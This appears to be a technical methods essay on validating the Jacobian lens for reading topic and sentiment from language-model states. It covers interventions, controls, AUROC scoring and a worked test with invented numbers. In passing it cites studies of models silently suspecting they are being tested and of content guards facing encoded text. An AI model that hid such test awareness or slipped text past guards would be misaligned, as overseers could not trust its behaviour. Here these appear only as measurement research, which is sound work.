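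The lens can also show a label for a property that the text lacks. Across programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation, telling the model to imagine that the text had a different property typically raised that property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, while the corresponding probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value. If a prompt mentions negative reviews, "negative" in a readout may come from that mention and not from the tone of the review.

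When counting characters, the model can use a value that doesn't appear in the lens at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of regular length. When it continued one of them, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When they asked how long the line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. Swapping the lens coordinates of the forties for those of the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke the line. The results were similar across 11 passages.

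In other cases, a property appears in the readout but the model doesn't seem to use it. For example, "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task the model was given with a Spanish passage. In a test on eight passages, the researchers swapped the coordinates of the passage's language with those of another language, such as "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

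Dehaene and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which depends on the lens's directions, and routine prediction, which doesn't. But the swap covered only the question's tokens and left the passage untouched, so the model could have continued in Spanish by taking the language directly from the passage, perhaps even along the same lens vector. The result shows that the model doesn't need the label at the question, but not that it never uses the label for routine prediction.

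### Removing the lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how the model performs without the content that the lens can read. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the state's components along the ten most active lens vectors. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical, and found answers in passages almost as well as before.

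This suggests that the model can classify sentiment without the words most prominent in the lens while it reads. It doesn't show that sentiment lies outside the lens's directions. To avoid blocking the answer itself, the researchers spared any word among the model's top ten predictions. When the model is about to answer "positive" or "negative", those two words would normally be in the top ten, so the procedure would have left their lens vectors alone at that position. The model may also have needed only the sentiment of individual words, which would make the task easy to solve in several ways.

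Topic gave a different result in one example, where the model was predicting a word in a clinical paper and the right prediction depended on what the paper was about. Without the active lens directions, the model still produced a plausible continuation, but it no longer reflected the paper's topic. In this and similar examples, the words whose directions were removed were often related to the missing context. Gurnee and colleagues selected these examples to show which predictions suffered. At most positions in ordinary text, the removal made much less difference.

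The sentiment and topic tests used different kinds of task, so their results don't show that models keep topic in a form the lens can read and keep sentiment elsewhere. Classifying sentiment means choosing between a few labels, whereas the clinical example required a specific word that fitted the topic. Across all 14 tasks, the model with the lens directions removed generally did well at classification and poorly at summarising, translating and other tasks that required it to generate text from what it had inferred. It might therefore classify the paper's topic correctly but lose the tone of a hostile review when asked to continue it.

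### What this implies for early layers

These experiments mostly concern the middle layers, where the Jacobian lens works best. If the lens can miss a property there while the model is using it, an empty readout in the first third of the layers isn't proof that the property is absent. But the experiments don't show that early layers contain sentiment or topic in a form the lens misses. Early layers may store only simpler information, such as the polarity of single words, which later layers use to work out the tone of a passage.

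The role of a lens vector can also change with depth, so it is risky to extrapolate from one set of layers to another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France in a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it between 38% and 54% hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Since the vector's effect differs between these two ranges, its role at 20% could be different again.

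An experiment could separate the three explanations by intervening on an early layer directly. It would use pairs of reviews, one favourable and one hostile, that both end with the same neutral sentence, such as "It ran for two hours." The researcher would work at the final full stop, where the current word is the same in both reviews and the sentiment has to come from earlier text:

1. At a layer about 20% of the way through, train a linear probe to tell the favourable reviews from the hostile ones, and test it on new pairs.
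2. Exchange the two reviews' components along the probe's direction at that layer, and let the model continue.
3. Record how the exchange changes the continuation and the scores of evaluative words ("great", "awful") and labels ("positive", "negative"). Do this for each text separately, so that opposite effects can't cancel.
4. Repeat with a question about the reviewer's opinion placed after the review. Because the model processes text from left to right, the question can't alter the states in the review.

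The exchange measures the effect of a full change in sentiment, so it avoids the problem with small changes near a threshold. Another control would hold the lens coordinates of the sentiment words at their original values in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they split concept vectors into a part that 16 lens vectors could account for and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder had no effect when they held the lens coordinates fixed.

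For early sentiment, the explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Sentiment is absent | The lens misses sayable sentiment | The model uses sentiment without naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on new pairs | chance | above chance | above chance |
| Effect of the exchange on the continuation | none | hostile and favourable wording changes | the continuation changes |
| Effect on sentiment words without a question | none | clear in individual texts, though the lens predicts little | little or none |
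| Effect on sentiment words after a question | none | clear | clear |
| Effect on the continuation with middle-layer lens coordinates held fixed | none | much smaller | mostly unchanged |

This test suits sentiment better than tense. A past-tense passage makes past-tense verbs likely but seldom the word "past", whereas a hostile review fits the label "negative" and also makes words like "awful" likely. Scoring words like "awful" separately from the labels would show whether the model fails to represent an opinion in words at all or only fails to use the label.

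A failed probe would rule out only sentiment that is linearly accessible at that position. The researcher would need to repeat the test at other positions, such as the end of the last evaluative sentence, before concluding that the layer lacks it. They should also analyse reviews with and without words like "awful" separately, because the layer could already hold lexical sentiment that the lens misses but not yet any sentiment that depends on context.

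## How to validate a lens for topic and sentiment

A test of a lens starts by checking the software for bugs, because a bug can produce an empty early readout as easily as the model can. The test then uses texts whose topic or sentiment the model demonstrably recognises. A readout that fits the text can still come from chance or from the text's own words, so the test also compares the lens with controls that would reveal chance matches, repeated words or a preference for common words.

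### Checking the code

The easiest check is to replace J_l with the identity matrix I. The Jacobian lens must then give exactly the same scores as the logit lens. In *JLence*, the largest difference between the two lenses' scores was 0.0 on all four models. Matching scores confirm that the lenses share the same normalisation and unembedding, but this check can't detect an error in J_l because it doesn't use J_l.

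The lens must also reproduce the model's own output when it reads the last layer. Some software libraries return the last state after applying the final normalisation, so a lens that normalises it again will give the wrong scores. Gemma 2 models also pass every score z through 30 × tanh(z/30). Leaving out this step wouldn't change the order of the tokens, so a ranked list would look right, but the word-set scores would be wrong.

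No computation remains at the last layer, so the derivative there is the identity I for a position's effect on itself and zero for its effect on any other position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* accordingly gives J_L = I. Code that averages over every pair of positions will give a smaller multiple of I. A sequence of S tokens has S(S+1)/2 pairs, of which only S contribute, so the average is 2/(S+1) times I, or about 0.016 times I for 128 tokens. The final normalisation removes this factor, so the logit lens and the Jacobian lens should still agree. They agree at the last layer even in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where the researchers fitted the Jacobian lens on a base model and took the unembedding from a fine-tuned one. If the derivative stops one layer early, as in the default recipe for Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian should be the identity at that layer instead.

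A finite-difference test is the only one of these checks that covers J_l in the early layers. Choose a random direction v, add εv to the states at layer l, and let F(ε) be the average final state over the prompts and positions used for J_l. Then

J_l v ≈ [F(ε) − F(−ε)] / 2ε

The two sides differed by 0.5% to 2.1% in *JLence*. On Gemma 2 9B, the error rose from 0.5% with a step of ε = 0.1 to 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001, because rounding errors became large relative to the difference between the two runs. A very large step would also fail, because the model isn't linear over long distances. The test catches a matrix transposed by mistake, which the identity check would miss because I is its own transpose. It also catches an all-zero Jacobian, a known fault on some Apple hardware.

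A lens can give poor readouts even when its derivative is correct. The GPT-2 replication's early readouts were poor, although it passed a much stricter numerical test. Before testing sentiment, it is therefore worth running the lens on prompts with a known unspoken word, such as the "Mars" question. If "Mars" doesn't appear in the middle layers, an empty readout for a review is very weak evidence that the model hasn't represented sentiment.

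### Choosing texts that the model understands

A lens can't recover a review's sentiment if the model never computed it. The researcher should therefore first ask the model whether each review is favourable or unfavourable, in a separate run with the question after the text, and keep only the reviews it classifies correctly. One correct answer isn't enough, because a random guess is right half the time. The researcher should use four wordings of the question, two for each order of the options, because random guesses would all be right only about 6% of the time.

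The prompt used to collect the readouts should contain only the review. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept in a prompt, without instructing the model to think about it, made the concept appear in the Jacobian lens's readouts on most trials.

Keeping only the reviews that the model classifies correctly makes the test easier than one on ordinary reviews, so the researcher should report how many reviews the filter removed. The rejected reviews can also help test whether a lens reads the model's state. If the model mistakes a sarcastic review for sincere praise, a lens that reads its state should return favourable words, even though the reviewer's opinion was hostile. If the lens output matches the human label instead, the lens is probably picking up something in the text that the model doesn't use for its answer.

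Predicting the next word is the wrong test for a Jacobian lens, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) also warns. Agreement with another interpretability tool is weak evidence, because both tools may make the same errors. The model's answers and actions are better evidence when they depend on the topic or sentiment.

### Scoring with AUROC

The usual measure for such a test is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For sentiment, it is the probability that a randomly chosen favourable review has a higher word-set score than a randomly chosen hostile one, counting ties as half. Suppose three favourable reviews score 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, and three hostile ones score 0.2, −0.3 and −0.7. The favourable review scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a favourable and a hostile review, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

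An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC suits a lens because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't need a neutral point, which word-set scores lack.

A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but has the wrong sign. The researcher therefore has to fix the sign in advance, with positive words counting as positive. Otherwise, they could get 0.45 by chance, flip the sign, and report 0.55.

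### Fixing the word sets, layers and positions

How well a lens score predicts can depend on which words it includes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker in its response. It scored the same states with two word sets. The set from Gurnee and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, while a larger set reached 0.717. The larger set scored 0.821 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but only 0.516 on the Triggers benchmark, which is close to chance.

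The smaller set had worked well in another study. Its score is the average for "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 198 positions where another tool had found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, along with 594 other positions, and got an AUROC of 0.853. The two studies also used different models, texts and standards of comparison, so the words may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a sentiment test that uses only "positive" and "negative" could easily fail where a list of fifty evaluative words would succeed.

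The test words should come from a dictionary or a separate set of development reviews. For one intervention, Gurnee and colleagues picked words that had already appeared in the lens's top 20 on the same prompts. That is a sensible way to choose what to remove, but it would make a test of readouts circular because the words would be certain to appear.

The researcher can compare layers, positions and ways of pooling the scores on the development reviews as often as needed, then run the final test once on held-out reviews. *U-Space* fixed its readout layer before the experiments, so it did not search over layers. To test early layers, the researcher might choose 10%, 20% and 30% of the model's depth in advance and apply the lens at the final full stop of a neutral closing sentence.

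All reviews of the same film should go on the same side of the split, because they share names, plot details and often opinions. Each matched pair should also stay together. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove wrong. A written plan with a held-out set meets both requirements with little extra work.

### How many topical words chance supplies

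People often test a lens for topic by looking through its readouts for related words. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the researcher has a list of 200 film words. A random token has a 0.4% chance of being on the list, so a random top ten contains

10 × 200 / 50,000 = 0.04

film words on average. That sounds negligible. But the first third of a 36-layer model has 12 layers, and a text of 100 tokens therefore gives 1,200 early readouts. Together they contain about 1,200 × 0.04 = 48 film words by chance. Someone who scrolls through the lists will meet one roughly every 25 lists.

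The problem gets worse if the researcher hasn't chosen the topic beforehand. With 20 possible topics and 200 words for each, every topic would get about 48 chance hits, and some of them would fall at suggestive places in the text.

A count above 48 could still be due to chance. Neighbouring layers tend to return the same tokens, so the hits are not independent and the count varies more. If the hits were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7, and a count of 80 film words would be more than four standard deviations above chance. If every chance hit lasted for six layers, there would be about eight separate hits, each counted six times. The standard deviation would then be about 17, and a count of 80 would be less than two standard deviations above chance.

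A lens may rank "film" or "scene" highly whatever the text is about, so random draws from the vocabulary are a poor baseline for real readouts. A better baseline is the count of the same 200 words in the readouts for football reports of similar length. The researcher can then compare whole texts instead of treating 1,200 overlapping lists as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence.

Picking the best of many layers and word sets also inflates AUROC. With 100 favourable and 100 hostile reviews, a score that is pure noise has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04. If a researcher tries 12 layers with five word sets each, and the 60 results are independent, the best AUROC will average about 0.59 even though the scores are only noise. On the held-out reviews, the same layer and word set would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

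### Controls and the errors they catch

| Control | What the researcher does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Input words alone | trains a classifier on the word counts of the same reviews | echo: the lens only repeats what the text already contains |
| Negation and word-matched pairs | compares texts that share evaluative words but differ in opinion | lexical cues: the lens adds up words and ignores how they combine |
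| Average token scores | subtracts each token's average over unrelated texts at the same layer | frequency: some words rank high for any text |
| Randomly rotated J | replaces J_l with J_l R, where R is a random rotation | chance structure: apt words appear without a real match to the state |
| Shuffled labels | reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole analysis | overfitting and selection |
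| Probe | trains a linear probe at the same layer and position | blaming the model for a failure of the lens |

Negation needs four sentences rather than two. A lens might simply become more positive whenever it meets "not", and it would then pass the test on "awful" and "not awful". Adding "good" and "not good" exposes this. If s is the word-set score,

interaction = [s(not awful) − s(awful)] − [s(not good) − s(good)]

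Suppose, with invented scores, that adding "not" changes the score for "awful" from −1.0 to +0.3 and the score for "good" from +1.0 to −0.6. The interaction is the difference between these changes, 1.3 − (−1.6) = 2.9. It should be positive if the lens reads contextual sentiment. If "not" adds the same amount to both sentences' scores, the interaction is zero.

Word-matched pairs can mislead if they all use the same word order. A lens that mostly reflects the latest evaluative word will get "good, not awful" and "awful, not good" wrong, because each ends on the word that doesn't apply. It will get "not awful but good" and "not good but awful" right, but only because the word that applies comes last. Using both word orders equally often cancels the effect.

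Subtracting average token scores matters most for top-ten lists, because it removes a lens's preference for common words. In GPT-2, that preference made a lens look better than it was. The subtraction doesn't change AUROC, because it moves every text's word-set score by the same amount. Subtracting the scores of control words within each text, as Gurnee and colleagues did, removes shifts that affect many words in one text but not in another.

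The rotated lens keeps the lengths of the lens vectors and the angles between them. The vectors for "great" and "wonderful" stay close together, but both now point in an arbitrary direction relative to the model's states. Gurnee and colleagues used this control in their search for attention heads that copy lens content between positions, and it works equally well for readouts. The real lens should outperform nearly all of, say, 100 rotated versions. The rotated versions also show how much separation a random direction gives. If favourable and hostile reviews differ by three standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions, and all directions vary equally, a random direction typically separates them by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC within about 0.01 of chance.

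Shuffled labels are the easiest control to misread. They show what the analysis would produce if the labels had no connection with the texts. If hostile reviews are longer than favourable ones, a score that only tracks length will easily beat the shuffled version. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) had this problem when it tested whether content guards, which are models that screen text for harmful material, could read text in 19 encodings. At least 10 conditions in one set of results and at least 7 in the other passed a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, even though the guard's base model couldn't decode them. The study counts these as false positives, on the assumption that the guard can't decode them either. Comparing texts of matched length cut the numbers to 1 and 3. Holding out whole items then removed another condition that had passed every earlier test. For reviews, the researcher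 should match length, genre and source before relying on a shuffled baseline.

The probe shows what a linear method could have found. It should be tested on the same held-out reviews and matched pairs as the lens, and a control task can show how much it can memorise. A probe trained on ordinary reviews may only learn which individual words go with each label, so a second probe should be trained on matched pairs whose adjectives don't appear in the test pairs.

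When fixed word lists are too narrow, people or models can judge whether each returned token is relevant, without knowing which lens or text it came from. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content in the internal states of safety-trained models, used blinded judgements and changed one part of the measurement at a time. The researchers replaced the fitted lens with the logit lens, then with a map shared between models, then with a lens refitted on other texts. They kept the prompts, positions and layers the same, and had each model process its own saved response again so that the words couldn't differ. If a sentiment result disappears when researchers refit the lens on another sample of text, it is probably a property of the original sample.

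### A worked sentiment test

Suppose a researcher has 400 held-out reviews, half favourable and half hostile, all ending with the sentence "It ran for two hours." The researcher decides in advance to apply the lens at the final full stop, at 20% of the model's depth, and to use two lists of 30 evaluative words. These figures are invented.

The lens separates the 400 reviews with an AUROC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval about 0.78 to 0.86), which is far above chance. Taken by itself, this result suggests that early readouts work.

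A classifier that uses only the word counts of the reviews reaches 0.81. The difference of 0.01 is well within the margin of error, so the lens does no better than counting words. The researcher then tries 200 word-matched pairs with the same neutral ending. The favourable text scores higher than its partner in 102 pairs, or 0.51, with an interval from about 0.44 to 0.58.

The lens recovers lexical sentiment at this layer, but there is no sign that it recovers contextual sentiment. The current token is a full stop in every review, so attention must have carried information about the earlier words to that position. Still, a word list would give the researcher everything the lens does, with much less computation.

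The lens and the word counts can have equal AUROCs without getting the same reviews right, so the researcher should also train a classifier on both scores together. If the combined AUROC is still 0.82, the lens is redundant. If it rises to 0.90, the lens provides information that the word counts lack, which might be tone or an accidental cue such as length.

The 0.51 comes from comparing each text only with its own partner. Pooling all the pairs could hide a real effect, because words like "superb" and "dreadful" may shift the score far more than their arrangement does. If the favourable text in every pair scored 0.1 higher than its partner, while scores varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled AUROC would be only 0.53, even though comparing within pairs would identify the favourable text in every pair.

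Testing a probe and a later layer helps explain the lens's score of 0.51. If a probe at the same position separates the matched pairs at 0.90, the model has combined the words and the lens misses the result. If the probe also scores about 0.5, the model probably does not yet represent the combined sentiment linearly at that position. If the lens reaches 0.85 on the same pairs halfway through the model, the texts and word lists are evidently good enough, so the failure has to do with the early layers.

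A topic test can follow the same plan. The researcher writes pairs of passages, one about a film and one about a football match, that end with the same sentence, such as "Nobody expected the ending". Half of the passages should avoid obvious words like "screen" and "goalkeeper". To score the test, the researcher should compare film words with words from several nearby topics, including theatre and television.

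### Testing whether the model uses what the lens reads

Like a successful probe, a readout that passes every control doesn't show that the model uses the information. That takes an intervention. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes the two simplest interventions compactly. With d as a lens vector of length 1,

steering: h ← h + αd

ablation: h ← h − (h · d) d

Steering adds a chosen amount, α, of the direction to the model's activations, and ablation removes whatever amount is already there. If the "awful" direction matters, steering along it should make the model rate a review as more negative, with a larger effect as α grows. Ablating it should make the model worse at recognizing a hostile review.

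A steering test for sentiment has to measure something other than the probability of the steered word, such as the model's prediction of how many stars the reviewer would give or whether the reviewer would see the film again. Steering along the Jacobian lens vector for "awful" should raise that word's probability by construction, so the rise confirms little more than that the derivative is correct.

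The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the state alone. Let v_s and v_t be the lens vectors of the source and target words, and let V be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. The swap is

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the state's two coordinates, and σ swaps them. We need the pseudoinverse because the vectors usually overlap. For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 3). Plain inner products would give 2.3 and 1.7, counting the overlap twice. The true coordinates are 2 and 0.5, since 2v_s + 0.5v_t = (2.3, 0.4, 0). After the swap they are 0.5 and 2, and the new state is (1.7, 1.6, 3), with the third number unchanged.

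If the two vectors have the same length, the swap reverses the sign of the state's component along v_s − v_t. With one word in each set, this is the same as reversing the sign of the word-set score.

That causes a problem for sentiment, because a word-set score of zero isn't neutral. Suppose the average score at some layer is −0.9, with favourable reviews around −0.6 and hostile ones around −1.2 (invented numbers). The swap moves a hostile review to +1.2, far beyond any normal review. It moves a favourable review to +0.6, making it more favourable when it should become less so. Exchanging the components of two real reviews, as Tigges and colleagues did with their sentiment direction, keeps both states within the normal range.

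Every intervention also needs a control like the one Khan and colleagues used, a random change of the same size at the same layers and positions. Without it, general damage to the model can look like a specific effect. When *JLence* removed 40 Jacobian lens directions from Gemma 2 9B, performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%. Removing a matched random subspace lowered it by 31.8%, so most of the drop had little to do with the lens.

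Random directions are a lenient comparison because the model may hardly respond to them. Directions for other meaningful words are a stricter one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) intervened on the language model Minerva-7B and corrected its answer 11 times with the target direction. A random direction, an unrelated word's direction and the true answer's direction corrected none, even though the true answer's direction disturbed the output as much as the target direction did. The controls are good, but the experiment used only 25 prompts, 18 of which share one kind of framing.

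The intervention should not change unrelated answers either. In *JLence*, swapping "France" for "China" changed several of the model's answers about France, as intended. In Gemma 2 9B, the same swap also raised the probability of Beijing as Germany's capital to 0.72, so it evidently changed something broader than France. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, that probability stayed at about 0.005. A sentiment swap should change the predicted star rating but not the model's answers about the film's plot, length or language.

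A swap can also succeed for a trivial reason. If the answer must be "positive" or "negative" and the researcher swaps those two lens vectors, the swap may change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this in their two-step questions by comparing swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. A component of the answer hidden in the intermediate word's vector wouldn't explain this gap.

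### Why a failed swap is ambiguous

If the swap leaves the star rating unchanged, the model may not be using sentiment at that layer, or the swap may have barely changed the state. The size of the change depends on the difference between the two coordinates, so if "great" and "awful" have similar coordinates, exchanging them does almost nothing, even if the model has stored the opinion along some other direction.

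Gurnee and colleagues used lens vectors to swap countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that each asked for a related fact. The model gave the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Success depended on how strongly the original concept's lens vector was present before the intervention. They suggest that the number swaps may have failed because the model works with small numbers outside the lens's directions, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the number words.

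A swap at the final full stop alone may also have no effect because later layers can still recover the opinion by attending to "awful" at an earlier position. Repeating the swap at every position, at double strength and with several word pairs makes a null result less ambiguous. The best check is to run a swap along the probe's direction at the same layer. If that changes the star rating and the lens swap doesn't, the model uses early sentiment and the lens has the wrong direction for it. If neither swap changes the rating, the cause remains unknown.

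### What each pattern of results supports

Each claim below applies only to the model, layers, positions and kinds of text tested. A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words related to falsity in Jacobian lens readouts and treats a low count as evidence that the model accepts a statement. A low count is convincing only if the same words do appear for statements that the model demonstrably rejects.

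| Pattern of results | What the researcher may claim |
|---|---|
| A code check fails | nothing about the model |
| The lens fails in the early and middle layers, on texts that the model classifies correctly | the test doesn't work with this lens or these words, and says nothing specific about early layers |
| Apt words appear, but no more often than in texts on other topics | no evidence that the lens recovers the topic |
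| The lens beats chance, matches the input words and fails on matched pairs | the lens recovers lexical sentiment only |
| The lens fails on matched pairs, and a probe succeeds at the same layer | the layer contains contextual sentiment that this lens misses |
| The lens and the probe both fail early and succeed later | the test found no linearly readable contextual sentiment at the early layer and position |
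| The lens beats the input words, the rotated lenses and the shuffled labels, and succeeds on matched pairs | the lens recovers contextual sentiment at that layer |
| The lens passes those tests, but a swap along its directions has no effect | the lens recovers contextual sentiment, but whether the model uses it there is unknown |
| The lens passes those tests, and interventions change related answers more than matched controls do | the lens recovers contextual sentiment along directions that affect the model's judgement |
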